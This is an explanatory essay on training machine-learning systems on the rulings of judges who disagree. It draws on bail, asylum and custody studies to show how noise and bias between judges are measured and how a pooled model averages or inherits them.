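# Automated systems trained on the rulings of judges who disagree

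## How a system learns from judges' rulings

Developers use court records of past rulings to train machine-learning systems. These programs learn from many past examples how the facts of a case relate to some answer, then produce an answer for new cases. Researchers have built such systems for bail, asylum, child custody, employment disputes and human rights claims. Some only forecast rulings, so that a lawyer can tell a client what to expect. Others produce a score that a judge reads before ruling, as in bail, sentencing and parole decisions in many American courts. But judges often decide similar cases differently, so a record of past rulings contains conflicting answers, usually with nothing to show which was right.

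*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a textbook chapter by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, distinguishes three forms of automation. The first involves no learning: programmers translate written rules into code, as agencies do for benefits eligibility. In the second, they train a system to reproduce people's past informal judgments, such as the marks teachers gave to essays. In the third, they train a system to predict an event, such as whether a borrower will repay, and base the decision on the prediction.

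Copying past judgments is attractive where the law lists what a judge may consider but gives no formula for deciding. In French custody law, as Zambrano (2025) explains in *The Judge Variable*, the Civil Code lists factors a judge may consider, including the child's wishes, each parent's capacities, earlier arrangements and violence between the parents, but does not specify how much weight each should carry. A programmer could not turn that list into a rule, but the 18,937 rulings Zambrano collected from judges who had applied it might contain one rule or several.

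### From court file to training example

Bail in New York City is the best example of the process, because *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) describes every step of it. Suppose the police arrest a 24-year-old for drug possession who has two earlier arrests and once missed a court date. At a short hearing soon after the arrest, a judge decides only where the defendant will wait for trial, not whether the defendant is guilty. The judge can release the defendant outright, set bail, or order detention. Most American states ask the judge to weigh both the risk of flight and the risk of a new crime. New York is one of a few that consider only the risk of flight, so the ruling should rest on a prediction of whether the defendant would fail to appear in court (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024, *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City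 Pretrial Data*).

The judge sees the defendant's charges and criminal record, plus a recommendation based on a six-item checklist that a local non-profit compiles. The checklist includes whether the defendant has a phone, an address in the city, and a job or a school place. The judge also sees the defendant in person, wearing the clothes they were arrested in.

The training data contains much less than the judge sees. Kleinberg and colleagues obtained records of arrests between November 2008 and November 2013, of which 758,027 led to a release decision. Each of these cases becomes one row in a table, and the recorded facts become its *features*, the inputs the model uses to predict. They are the defendant's age, current charge and prior record, including any missed court dates. The researchers deliberately left out race. The file they received also lacked other facts, including the defendant's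 job, family and manner in court, and the details of any charge but the most serious. Two defendants with identical rows may therefore have looked quite different to the judges who saw them, so some of the apparent disagreement between judges may come from differences between cases that the table doesn't record.

The ruling supplies the *label*, the answer that the model must learn to predict, which here is 1 for release and 0 for detention. The hearing had three possible results, but the label has only two values because Kleinberg and colleagues treat the judge's choice of a bail amount and the defendant's ability to pay it as a single decision. They therefore count a defendant who could not raise the money as detained by the judge, whatever the judge intended.

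Datasets from other courts use different labels. *The CLC-UKET Dataset* (2024), built from decisions of the United Kingdom's employment tribunals, has four: the claimant wins, loses, partly wins, or "other". Zambrano has three (the child lives with the mother, with the father, or with both in turn) and dropped 966 rulings that fitted none of them. A label can also be a number. In the research that *Bringing order into the realm of Transformer-based language models* (2023) surveys, models predict a charge as a category and a prison term as a quantity. For human rights cases, the usual label is a string with one digit for each article of the convention, 1 if the court found a violation and 0 if it did not. *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction* (2022) objects to this scheme because a 0 can mean either that the court rejected a claim or that nobody made one.

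*A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice* (Emory and Grossman, 2026) explains that human-applied labels provide the "ground truth" for training and testing. Whatever form the label takes, the procedure counts a prediction as an error only when it differs from the label.

Training itself is a search for a function *m* that takes the features *x* of a case and returns a probability *m(x)* between 0 and 1. Kleinberg and colleagues used gradient-boosted decision trees, a long series of small branching questionnaires (is the defendant under 25? any missed court date?) in which each new tree corrects what the earlier ones got wrong. To steer the search they used a penalty, or loss, for each row with label *y*:

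L = −[ *y* log *m(x)* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *m(x)*) ]

If the model gives the 24-year-old a 0.7 probability of release and the judge did release this defendant, only the first term counts and the penalty is −log 0.7, about 0.36. If the judge ordered detention, the penalty is −log 0.3, about 1.20. Confident mistakes get far larger penalties than hesitant ones. The search looks for the trees that make the total penalty over all rows small.

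A complex enough set of trees could memorise the table, which would be useless for new cases. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore trained on 443,751 cases and set aside 110,938 for testing. They also split the training cases into five parts, fitted models of varying complexity on four, and chose the complexity that did best on the fifth.

To turn a probability into a decision, someone has to choose a *cut-off*, the value above which the system outputs "release" and below which it outputs "detain". If the 24-year-old's probability is 0.7, a cut-off of 0.5 sends him or her home, while a cut-off of 0.8 means jail. Kleinberg and colleagues fix the cut-off indirectly. They rank the defendants and release them in order until they reach a chosen share, such as the 73.6% whom the city's judges released. Either way, the cut-off is set outside the model, so a court with crowded jails might lower it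 without retraining the model.

### Predicting a ruling, predicting an event, recommending a decision

With the same rows and a different label, the same method yields a model of something else. Kleinberg and colleagues built both kinds. One model has the judge's ruling as its label and estimates how likely a judge is to release a given defendant. The other has the defendant's later conduct as its label and estimates how likely that defendant is to miss a court date, as 15.2% of those released did. (For the detained there is no conduct to record, a gap that a later section takes up under the name of selective labels.)

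The two models can give very different results for the same person. Among the 1% of defendants with the highest predicted risk, the predicted rate of failure to appear was 62.6%, but the judges released 48.5% of them. A defence lawyer who wants to predict the outcome of a hearing needs the model of rulings, though that model would be a poor guide to who comes back to court.

A third task is to recommend what a judge *should* rule. Neither probability is enough for this, because a recommendation also needs a goal and a view of how the prediction bears on it. New York bail law comes unusually close to supplying both, because it directs judges to consider only one risk. By contrast, Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a sentence also depends on deterrence, retribution and remorse, which no one has measured, so a good forecast of reoffending would not show how to sentence better.

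Outside the criminal courts, there is often no later event to forecast. Laqueur and Copus (2020), in *Machines Finding Injustice*, find no plausible event in most areas of law that could show a judge, for example, whether a workplace was a hostile environment, whether someone breached a contract, or whether a claimant is entitled to disability benefits. A developer who wants to automate such decisions has only the rulings to train on, and can then very easily present a forecast of what judges would do as advice about what they ought to do. Moving from one to the other needs its own justification. Medvedeva, Ustun and colleagues warn in a study of court forecasting that predicting judgments is "a very different task from actual decision-making". *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) goes further, arguing that such systems might help a lawyer spot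 a weakness in a brief but should neither decide cases nor give a judge a final recommendation. Laqueur and Copus also suggest a more modest use, which is to compare each ruling with the model's forecast and send the most surprising rulings to an appeal court for human judges to review.

Much of the research literature does not achieve even the first of the three tasks. Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, surveyed more than 150 papers that set out to predict court decisions and found that about 7% did so. A common problem is that researchers tend to take the features from the facts in the published judgment. The court writes the judgment when it already knows the result, which may affect how it describes the facts. *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (2022) therefore distinguishes "forecasting" from two easier exercises, finding the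 outcome stated in a judgment and sorting finished judgments by outcome. The bail data largely avoid this problem because the charge and the defendant's record exist before the hearing begins.

### One case, one judge

A single judge decides most cases. In the American federal courts, as Laqueur and Copus describe them, one judge rules at first instance, three hear an appeal, and nine sit on the Supreme Court, but only a fraction of cases are appealed. So the 24-year-old's row has only one label, and nobody knows how another judge would have ruled on the same file.

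Fischman (2014), in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, describes this gap in terms of medical trials. Each judge is like a treatment, each case is like a patient, and the rulings the other judges would have given are unobserved "potential outcomes". Giving several judges the same file could fill the gap, but Zambrano reports that recruiting judges for such an experiment has proved impractical, partly because they take offence at the suggestion that they might be inconsistent.

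Comparing judges' ordinary records is easier but can mislead. A judge who detains half of all defendants may be severe, or may work where the police bring in the most serious cases. Random assignment rules out the second explanation because, over many cases, every judge receives much the same mixture. Any lasting difference in their release rates must then come from the judges. Samaha (2009) notes in *Randomization in Adjudication* that American courts assign cases by lottery hundreds of thousands of times a year, and that one benefit is a continuing natural experiment on what influences judges.

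New York's bail courts assign defendants to whichever judge is on duty, with no formal random draw. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that this is as good as random among cases from the same borough, courthouse, year, month and day of the week. They sorted the cases into 1,628 such groups and used the 577 in which at least five judges had sat. These groups averaged 909 cases and about 13 judges. Within them, lenient and strict judges had received defendants with similar recorded characteristics. This supports the argument, though the defendants could still have differed in ways that were not recorded.

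Random assignment makes judges' rates of ruling comparable, but those rates don't show how often the judges would agree on the same case. Fischman imagines two judges who each find for the plaintiff in 50% of cases. They may favour the same plaintiffs every time, or exactly opposite ones, or both may be deciding at random. The method also assumes that one judge's rulings do not affect another's. Fischman thinks this may be reasonable for many administrative tribunals. It is doubtful in a court that follows precedent, because earlier rulings there are meant to influence later ones.

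### Precedent, and rows that all count the same

A precedent is an earlier decision that bears on a later one. It is *binding* if the later court must follow it, as a trial court must follow the higher courts above it in common-law countries such as the United States and England. It is *persuasive* if the later court may consider it but need not follow it, as with a ruling from another country or from a court of equal rank. *Unpacking the Court* (Kornhauser and Sager, 1986) makes the same distinction when it describes the work of earlier judges as "authoritative or instructive". A lawyer who reads a hundred past cases therefore sorts them first, because one judgment from the highest court may settle the question and make most of the others irrelevant.

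Ordinary training does no such sorting. It minimizes a sum of penalties, one for each row, all weighted equally. If the state's highest court had changed the test for release halfway through the New York data, its judgment would have been at most one row among 443,751, alongside many thousands of rulings under the old test. A developer can correct for this by giving some rows more weight, deleting rulings that a higher court has since overturned, or adding the date and the court as features, but someone has to think of doing so and know the law well enough to do it.

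Weights can also arise by accident. Zambrano's 18,937 rulings come from 10,306 cases because each child in a family gets a separate row, so a routine dispute over three children counts three times as much as a landmark judgment about one. Emory and Grossman warn that a tool trained on cases from some jurisdictions may perform badly in others, where precedents, procedural rules and judges' tendencies differ. Copus's dissertation, *Machine Learning and the Reliability of Adjudication*, uses the term "statistical precedent" for using models of past decisions to assess and improve an adjudication system. The term is apt, but past rulings influence such a model through their number rather than, as in law, through the rank of the court that gave them.

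Suppose a second 24-year-old has the same charge, the same two arrests and the same missed date as the first. One judge released the first defendant, and another judge in the same courthouse detained the second. Both cases go into the table. This raises two questions. The first is whether training averages the disagreement away, copies it or enlarges it, and whether the effect is different for random differences between judges (noise) and differences that mostly lean the same way (bias). The second is how to fairly treat a third defendant with the same file, who arrives after the system is in use and can point to one earlier ruling for release and one against.

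## How much judges disagree and how it is measured

Two conflicting rulings affect a trained system differently depending on why they conflict. One judge may be harsher than the other with everyone, or only with this kind of defendant, or may have been tired that morning. *Noise* (2021), a book by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, offers a convenient way to separate these possibilities.

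### Bias, noise and a small bench

Suppose that every case has a right sentence, in months, and that several judges decide the same cases. *Bias* is error that leans the same way across many decisions, and its simplest measure is the average error. *Noise* is unwanted variation between decisions that ought to be the same. Its measure is the spread (the standard deviation) of the judges' sentences in one case around their own average. Squaring every error and taking the mean gives a total that splits exactly in two:

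mean squared error = bias² + noise²

The squaring has a point. A sentence six months too long and another six months too short average out to no error at all, but neither defendant got the right sentence, and both mistakes add to the total. Here is an invented bench of three:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 9 | 24 | 30 | 21 |
| Judge B | 18 | 24 | 39 | 27 |
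| Judge C | 18 | 33 | 48 | 33 |
| Whole bench | 15 | 27 | 39 | 27 |
| Right sentence | 12 | 24 | 36 | 24 |

The judges' average sentence is three months too long in every case, so their bias is 3 months, and its square is 9. The squared errors of the nine sentences average 39. Subtracting 9 leaves 30 for the square of the noise, so the noise is a spread of about five and a half months.

Most of the 30 is *level noise*, the differences in judges' overall severity. Judge A averages six months below the bench and Judge C six months above, which accounts for 24. The other 6 is *pattern noise*, the variation that remains after subtracting each judge's severity. Judge B is neither harsh nor lenient overall, but gives three months more than the bench in case 1 and three months fewer in case 2. B may take burglary seriously and fraud lightly, or may have heard case 1 late on a Friday and would have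 given 15 months on the Monday. Kahneman and colleagues call such day-to-day variation *occasion noise* and treat it as a component of pattern noise. Separating it from a settled habit requires the same judge to decide the same case twice, so it can't be done with a table that has only one sentence per judge per case.

For yes-or-no rulings, noise is directly related to *agreement*, the probability that two judges would decide the same case the same way. If a share *p* of a large bench would grant a case, noise² for that case is *p*(1 − *p*), and two judges picked at random disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is twice noise². More noise therefore always means less agreement. Bias is not linked to agreement in this way, and computing it requires the bottom row of the table, which no court has.

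One judge's prejudice against a group is bias in that judge, but across the bench it can look like noise. Suppose two defendants, one from a minority and one not, have identical cases for which 24 months is the right sentence. All three judges give the majority defendant 24. Judge A gives the minority defendant 30, Judge B gives 24, and Judge C, who leans the other way, gives 18. The bench averages 24 months for both defendants, so the judges have no bias on average and all the error counts as noise. If Judge C had also given the minority defendant 24, the bench would show a bias of two months against that defendant, and the other four months of Judge A's error would still count as noise. If all three had given the minority defendant 30, they would agree perfectly and there would be no noise, but that defendant would serve six months too many.

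### Many judges, one file

The most direct way to measure disagreement among judges is to give many of them the same file. Such experiments are rare, but the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the American federal courts, published one in 1974, *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Eldridge and Partridge, 1974). As Kahneman and colleagues recount it, fifty judges read identical reports on twenty defendants and set a sentence for each. In sixteen of the twenty cases, they disagreed on whether to imprison the defendant at all. For one man convicted of extortion, the sentences ranged from three years in prison to twenty years plus a $65,000 fine. Eldridge and Partridge concluded that judges differed substantially over who needed to go to prison and for how long.

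Kahneman and colleagues base their own estimates on a larger survey from 1981, in which 208 federal judges sentenced the same sixteen invented defendants. The judges unanimously chose prison in only three cases. The average sentence was seven years, and two judges picked at random would have differed by an average of nearly four years over the same defendant. Level noise (differences in the judges' average severity) and pattern noise (disagreement about which defendants deserved longer terms) came to about 2.4 years each. Making every judge equally severe on average would therefore have removed only half of the variance.

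In experiments like these, every judge has exactly the same facts, so nobody can put the disagreement down to something that one judge saw and another did not. The weakness is that no one goes to prison. A judge with a paper file has no defendant in the room and no lawyers to argue, and may settle on a number more casually than in court. (Panels avoid this problem, since their members vote on the same real case; the European Court of Human Rights even publishes its split votes.)

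Comparisons of real caseloads find smaller differences. Anderson, Kling and Stith, in *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, estimated that in 1986–87 the average sentences of two typical federal judges with comparable caseloads differed by about 17%, or 4.9 months. But averaging over a caseload largely cancels pattern noise, because a judge who is harsh on fraud and lenient on burglary ends up with an average close to that of other judges. The 17% therefore mainly measures level noise, and judges probably disagreed more about individual defendants. Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback attribute most of the unwarranted disparity of that period to judges' differing philosophies of sentencing, which are unlikely to change from day to day.

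### The asylum courts

The most heated argument over how to measure judges' disagreement is about the American immigration courts. Their judges, who work for the Department of Justice, decide whether an asylum applicant has a well-founded fear of persecution in their home country because of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a social group. Within a court, clerks assign nearly all cases at random.

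Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007), in *Refugee Roulette*, analysed about 140,000 decisions made by 225 US immigration judges between 2000 and 2004. They compared judges in the same court who had ruled on applicants of the same nationality. In Miami, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombians and another to 88%. Two New York judges who shared a suite of offices granted 5% and 96% of Albanian claims. In Los Angeles, one judge granted 9% of 117 Chinese claims and a colleague granted 81% of 118. With caseloads of that size, chance differences in the cases assigned might create a gap of 25 percentage points between the court's highest and lowest grant rates, but would be very unlikely to create the 72-point gap between these two judges.

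Ramji-Nogales and colleagues also counted the judges whose grant rate was more than 50% above or below their own court's average, and found 24 among about 74 in Los Angeles, Miami and New York. This count is less informative than the raw gaps because the threshold depends on the average. Miami's average was 23%, so a judge there who granted 38% was an outlier. New York's average for Albanians was 67%, so even a judge who granted every Albanian claim would not have been an outlier.

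Some of the differences were related to the judges' backgrounds. Female judges granted 53.8% of claims and male judges 37.3%. Judges who had never worked for the immigration enforcement agencies granted 48.2%, while those with eleven or more years there granted 31.3%. These gaps are level noise because they are lasting differences between judges. They do not show which judges were right, and Ramji-Nogales and colleagues warn that a judge far from the average may be the one deciding fairly.

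The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reached similar results with more data. GAO's *Asylum* (2016) covered 595,795 applications completed between 1995 and 2014. From May 2007 onwards, individual New York judges granted between 22.9% and 83.3% of "affirmative" applications, which people file on their own initiative before the government tries to remove them. In Los Angeles the range was 0% to 31.3%. After controlling for the factors it could, including the applicant's nationality and whether the applicant had a lawyer, GAO estimated that the same representative applicant's chance of being granted asylum would still vary from judge to judge by 47 percentage points for affirmative applications. The gap was 57 points for "defensive" applications, in which people already facing removal ask for asylum in court.

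GAO could not control for the merits of the claims because the courts' case system does not record them. Its interviews also suggest that some of the variation is lawful. Several immigration judges pointed to the discretion the law gives them. For example, one judge may accept credible testimony alone, while another requires supporting documents.

### Gaps in rates and agreement on cases

Auerbach and Sobel (2026), in *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents*, reply that both studies confuse *disparity*, the difference between judges' average rates, with agreement. As Fischman's example of two evenly split judges showed, judges with equal average rates can agree on anything from none of their cases to all of them. Auerbach and Sobel also identify the 47 and 57 points as the widths of 95% prediction intervals, so these figures are close to the gap between the judges with the highest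 and lowest rates, not the gap between two ordinary judges.

The objection that grant rates don't show how often judges agree is logically sound, but the rates do limit how often they can agree. If one judge would grant a share *p* of a set of cases and another a share *q*, they must disagree on at least |*p* − *q*| of the cases, because the more generous judge grants that many more. Their rate of agreement must therefore lie between |*p* + *q* − 1| and 1 − |*p* − *q*|. For the two Miami judges at 5% and 88%, agreement would be between 7% and 17%, provided that they drew similar Colombian applicants. Grant rates reveal little about agreement unless they are far apart, as they were for the pairs of judges that made *Refugee Roulette* famous. A fairer objection is that such pairs are not typical.

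To estimate what is typical, Auerbach and Sobel took affirmative applications filed between May 2007 and September 2014. They left out defensive ones because some people may decide whether to apply only after learning who their judge is. They matched each case with a second judge, drawn at random from those holding hearings in the same court on the same day, which left 92,218 cases in the 16 busiest courts. A statistical model then estimated each judge's probability of granting the case, using the applicant's nationality, language, dependants and dates, along with the judge's background. If those probabilities are *p* and *q*, the probability of agreement is

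1 − *p* − *q* + 2*pq* + 2*c*

where *c*, the covariance, is a measure of how far facts missing from the data push the two judges in the same direction. Only one judge ever rules on a case, so the data cannot supply *c*, and the answer depends on what one assumes about the missing facts. These are Auerbach and Sobel's results for the 16 courts together:

| Assumption about the missing facts | Agreement |
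|---|---|
| They push the two judges in opposite directions, as far as the rates allow | 62.7% |
| They have no effect | 73% |
| They push the judges together as much as the recorded facts do | 78.2% |
| Twice as much as the recorded facts | 82.7% |
| Three times as much | 85.9% |
| As far as the rates allow | 88.4% |

The lowest figure would require judges to read the same evidence in opposite ways, so that a convincing witness helped an applicant before one judge and hurt the applicant before another. Auerbach and Sobel reasonably set this figure aside. They prefer 78.2% because the recorded facts include nothing about the merits of the individual claim, so the missing facts should matter at least as much as the recorded ones. They say this is roughly the level of agreement on a bench of eight judges where seven would rule the same way. They conclude that the blanket condemnation of these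 judges is largely unsubstantiated.

However, judges disagree much more in some courts than in others. In New York, which grants 55.8% of the applications, two judges' estimated chances of granting the same case differed by 21 percentage points on average, and they would agree in only about 60% of cases if the missing facts had no effect. In Los Angeles, which grants 8.8%, the average gap was 5.8 points. Agreement there was above 80% if the missing facts had no effect, and above 70% under any assumption about them.

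Much of the high agreement among judges in Los Angeles comes from the court's low grant rate. Two judges who each granted a share *g* of cases at random would agree with probability *g*² + (1 − *g*)². That is 83.9% at Los Angeles's grant rate of 8.8%, and 96.6% at Atlanta's rate of 1.7%. A court that refuses nearly everyone can therefore approach perfect agreement even if its judges ignore the merits of each case.

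Statisticians often correct agreement rates for the agreement that chance alone would produce. Auerbach and Sobel do not, arguing that judges looking at the same case are never independent, so chance is a strange baseline. That is a fair argument against treating the corrected figure as the truth, but it does not make the uncorrected figure more informative. Across the 16 courts, deciding cases by lot at each court's own rate would produce 67.5% agreement. The preferred estimate of 78.2% is about a third of the way from that figure to unanimity.

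A high agreement rate can also hide how much an applicant's success depends on the judge. If two Los Angeles judges each granted 8.8% of cases and agreed in 90% of all cases, each would grant 5% that the other would refuse, and only 3.8% of applicants would win before both. Most applicants who won before one judge would therefore have lost before the other. Auerbach and Sobel define a measure for this, the chance that a second judge would agree given what the first decided, but they report estimates only for overall agreement.

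The 78.2% figure measures agreement on whether the applicant ends up with asylum, which is different from agreement on whether the claim is good. In Auerbach and Sobel's data, judges granted 29.6% of applications and denied 10.3%. Applicants withdrew 17.5% and abandoned 6.4%, and the other 36.2% ended in some other way. GAO explains that "other" includes cases that a judge closed without reaching the merits because the government had chosen not to press for removal. All of these outcomes except grants count as "not granted", so only about one in seven cases in that category is an actual denial. Two judges therefore count as agreeing whenever the government would have dropped the case before either of them. This choice is defensible because an applicant who draws a severe judge may withdraw for that very reason, and leaving withdrawals out would hide some of the judge's influence. GAO also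 kept such cases in its rates, while Ramji-Nogales and colleagues removed them.

Comparing judges with their peers also cannot detect a bias that they all share, as Auerbach and Sobel acknowledge. If every judge in a court undervalued the testimony of applicants who used an interpreter, this would not lower the court's rate of agreement. In the decomposition, agreement measures noise but not bias².

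The evidence supports less than either side claims. The 88.4% ceiling follows from the estimated grant rates and requires no assumption about missing facts. If those estimates are sound, at least 11.6% of applicants would have had a different outcome before another judge sitting in the same court on the same day. On the preferred assumption, the share is more than 20%. Outcomes are far from random, but for a person who fears persecution, that is still a lot to leave to a clerk's random assignment of cases.

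### A consistency score that follows the grant rate

*Bias, Consistency, and Partisanship in U.S. Asylum Cases* (Raman, Vera and Manna, 2022) draws a much harsher conclusion from nearly six million immigration court proceedings. It argues, on weak evidence, that the political climate and the individual judge, more than the merits of the case, determine whether an applicant wins.

Raman and colleagues call two cases similar if the applicants had the same nationality and the decisions came from the same court in the same five-year period. A judge's consistency score is the average share of other judges' rulings in similar cases that matched the judge's own. The mean score was 0.79, but only 12.9% of applications succeeded, and random decisions at that rate would match about 78% of the time. The score also compares rulings on different people, whose claims may have had nothing else in common.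 It mostly reflects how lopsided a court's outcomes are. Judges who granted fewer applications tended to score higher (the correlation was −0.82), and Raman and colleagues acknowledge that a place such as El Paso, where asylum is rare, would score well. Female judges' lower average score, 0.77 against 0.80 for men, may reflect little more than their higher grant rates.

A deeper problem with the main result, that two scores explain 58.5% of the variation in outcomes, is that one of the scores is calculated from the outcome itself. This "partisanship" score is the share of similar cases decided under a different political climate that came out the opposite way. If 10% of those cases ended in a grant, a case that ended in a grant scores 0.9 and a case that ended in a refusal scores 0.1, so anyone who knows the score can tell the outcome. Raman and colleagues concede that this is "leakage",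 which means using the answer to predict the answer. The judges' consistency scores on their own predicted outcomes less accurately than assuming that every applicant lost.

### Houston's bail magistrates

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also studies bail, with an approach closer to the training procedure in the previous section. In Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, most people arrested for minor offences are released automatically. The exceptions, such as people accused of domestic violence or of a new offence while on release, go before a magistrate, who can grant a "personal bond", a promise to return, or require a "secured bond", for which the defendant must put up money. The data cover 22,361 of these rulings, made by 21 magistrates between 2020 and 2025. Only 17.5% of the rulings granted a personal bond.

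Manchanda and colleagues fitted a separate model to each judge's rulings, as Zambrano did for French custody judges. Each model was a small decision tree, at most five questions deep, using factors such as age and earlier warrants. Usually many trees fit a magistrate's record almost equally well, so they collected all of the near-best ones, between 7 and 1,188 per magistrate. They labelled a ruling "unexplainable" if all of that magistrate's trees predicted it incorrectly. About 18% of rulings received this label, with rates for individual magistrates ranging from 2% to 33%.

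Manchanda and colleagues checked the paperwork for 100 of these rulings, which might look arbitrary, and found an explanation for every one. Some were clerical errors, such as a form with boxes ticked for both kinds of bond. In others, the magistrate knew of charges or custody outside the county, which the data did not include. The rest depended on details of the offence. For example, two defendants had similar rows in the data because each faced a family assault charge of the same class. One had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle. The other had repeatedly punched his wife and struck a three-month-old baby. Few people would call it inconsistent that the first got a personal bond and the second did not.

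Manchanda and colleagues then discarded the unexplainable rulings and fitted new trees to the rest. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the new trees matched at least 85% of the remaining rulings, and the paper concludes that judges generally behave like simple algorithms. That conclusion is too generous, because removing the rulings that trees get wrong raises their accuracy on the rest. For one magistrate, the best tree matched 66% of all rulings, while a tree matched 92% of those left after the removal. The hand check shows that the discarded rulings had reasons, but those reasons were not in the data, and a developer with the same data would be no better able to learn them.

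The magistrates' trees differed. Age mattered for all 21 magistrates, the number of earlier warrants mattered for 19, and whether the defendant was African American ranked among the leading features for 12. If that last feature reflects prejudice in some magistrates and not in others, the situation is the same as Judge A's above, where a judge's bias partly appears as noise across the bench. One magistrate's trees erred in about 6% of that magistrate's own remaining cases and far more often on two colleagues' cases. For defendants aged 24 or younger, the trees for another two magistrates gave opposite answers 94% of the time, but this figure compares the predictions of fitted trees, not the rulings of two people on the same defendants.

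To get closer to actual rulings, Manchanda and colleagues matched similar cases. They took a case, found a near neighbour decided by the same magistrate and another decided by a colleague, and checked whether the outcomes were the same. They report that magistrates matched their own earlier or later rulings about 76% of the time and their colleagues' only about 55%, which they call close to random guessing. (The paper is not consistent on the first figure. The description of its own chart puts most magistrates at 60% to 70%.)

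The 55% depends partly on which cases counted as neighbours. "Near" meant similar on the recorded features, with extra weight for important ones such as age and type of offence, so the two family assault defendants could easily have been neighbours. The pairs also came only from the cases left after the removal, each of which at least one of its own magistrate's trees predicts correctly. That filter raises self-consistency and may also exaggerate the differences between magistrates. The magistrates' caseloads differed too. A model that guessed the magistrate from the facts of a case was right 12.7% of the time, compared with 4.8% for blind guessing.

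The comparison with random guessing is also doubtful. Two magistrates who granted personal bonds at random, at the overall rate of 17.5%, would agree about 71% of the time, so 55% would be well below chance. Either these magistrates tend to rule in opposite ways, which seems unlikely, or personal bonds were much more common in the matched pairs than in the whole caseload. That could happen if magistrates with few cases and high grant rates counted as much as busy ones, or if the sample had roughly equal numbers of each outcome. Manchanda and colleagues balanced the outcomes when they fitted their trees, but they report no such step for the matched pairs. Without knowing the mix of outcomes in those pairs, nobody can convert the 55% into how often two Houston magistrates would agree about the same defendant.

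The gap between 76% and 55% is better evidence than either number alone. Facts missing from the record should add about as much noise to a comparison with a magistrate's own cases as to a comparison with a colleague's, so they cannot easily explain why the first figure is 21 points higher. Part of the gap probably reflects real differences between magistrates, but the filtering and the uneven caseloads make it hard to tell how much. A direct test would give several of the magistrates the same hundred hearing files, including the details the database leaves out, and give each of them a few of the files a second time.

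## What a model learns from rulings that conflict

A developer could train one model on the rulings of all 21 Houston magistrates without recording who made each ruling. Such a *pooled model* returns a single probability for each set of facts, however much the magistrates disagreed. That probability depends on how the model is trained and on which magistrates hear which cases.

### One probability from many judges

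Suppose that 100 defendants in the training data have the same row as the 24-year-old, and that judges released 60 of them. The model has no way to tell the 100 apart, so it must give them all the same probability *m*. Their average penalty is then

−[ 0.6 log *m* + 0.4 log(1 − *m*) ]

An answer of 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.98 per row, because the model is confidently wrong about 40 people. An answer of 0.5 gives 0.69, and the lowest possible penalty is 0.67, at *m* = 0.6. For any other release rate *q*, the penalty is lowest at *m* = *q*, because that is the only point where its slope, (1 − *q*)/(1 − *m*) − *q*/*m*, is zero. Training therefore pushes the model towards the rate at which judges released people with the same recorded facts.

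That rate mixes the habits of different judges. Let *p*ⱼ(*x*) be the probability that judge *j* releases a defendant with features *x*, and let P(judge *j* | *x*) be the share of such defendants who come before judge *j*. Adding up over all the judges gives

P(release | *x*) = Σⱼ P(judge *j* | *x*) · *p*ⱼ(*x*)

If one judge hears 70% of these cases and releases 90% of the defendants, while a colleague hears the other 30% and releases 20%, a model trained on both judges' rulings will predict a release probability of about 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. The prediction is only approximate because few rows in a real table are identical, so the model has to estimate from similar cases.

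This average weights each judge by their share of the caseload, so a judge who hears twice as many cases counts twice as much. Zambrano reports that 20 presiding judges (about 1.5% of the total) handled nearly half of the cases in the French custody data.

If a court assigns cases at random, each judge hears the same share of every kind of case, so the weights do not depend on *x* and the pooled model learns the average of the bench. Suppose that ten judges have equal caseloads. Nine release 80% of the defendants from some minority, and the tenth, out of prejudice, releases none. The model gives defendants from that minority a 72% probability of release, so the tenth judge's prejudice lowers their probability by 8 points instead of 80. Averaging dilutes one judge's bias in this way, but it does not reduce a bias that the whole bench shares. If all ten judges release 80% of majority defendants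 and 60% of minority defendants in similar cases, the model learns the same 20-point gap.

An average can also fail to describe any individual judge. If half the judges always release people accused of drug possession and always detain people accused of theft, while the other half do the reverse, the pooled model gives everyone a 50% probability of release. Each judge follows a clear rule, but anyone who looked only at the model would think the judges were deciding at random.

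### Courts, dates and names

Random assignment usually operates within one courthouse, while training data often come from many. Suppose two courts have equal caseloads, but for the same kind of case, the northern court releases 80% of defendants and the southern court 20%. Without location data, the model minimizes its penalty by predicting 50% for everyone, which gives a penalty of 0.69 per row. If the data include the defendant's postcode, the model can predict 80% in the north and 20% in the south, which lowers the penalty to 0.50. Training will therefore lead the model to use the postcode, although living in the south does not make a defendant more dangerous. In the formula, the postcode changes P(judge *j* | *x*), so it acts as a proxy for the judges.

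Other features can do the same. If a severe judge retires in 2012, the year of the case separates that judge's rulings from the successor's. If one judge hears all the domestic violence cases, the charge identifies the judge, and no amount of data can show whether the court treats such cases severely or just assigns them to a severe judge. Deleting the judges' names from the file does not prevent any of this.

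The developer will see only that the postcode made the model more accurate. The economist Daniel Chen (2018), in *Judicial Analytics and the Great Transformation of American Law*, warns against taking that as a good sign, because a highly accurate model has to include facts that ought not to affect rulings as well as facts that ought to. One of his examples is the date of a decision. In the federal appeals courts, an average of about 8% of cases have a dissenting judge, and the share is 5 to 6 percentage points higher in the quarter before a presidential election than in the quarter after one. Chen adds in *Machine Learning and the Rule of Law* that asylum judges are two percentage points more likely to refuse an applicant if they granted the previous case. A model given the date and the previous ruling would predict decisions more accurately but would be a worse guide to the law.

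Adding the judge's name to the features makes the model predict *p*ⱼ(*x*), which reflects that one judge's habits, instead of the average. This suits a lawyer who knows which judge will hear the case and needs a forecast. But if the system decides cases, someone must choose which judge's name to enter, and a defendant whose file is entered under a severe judge's name will get a severe ruling.

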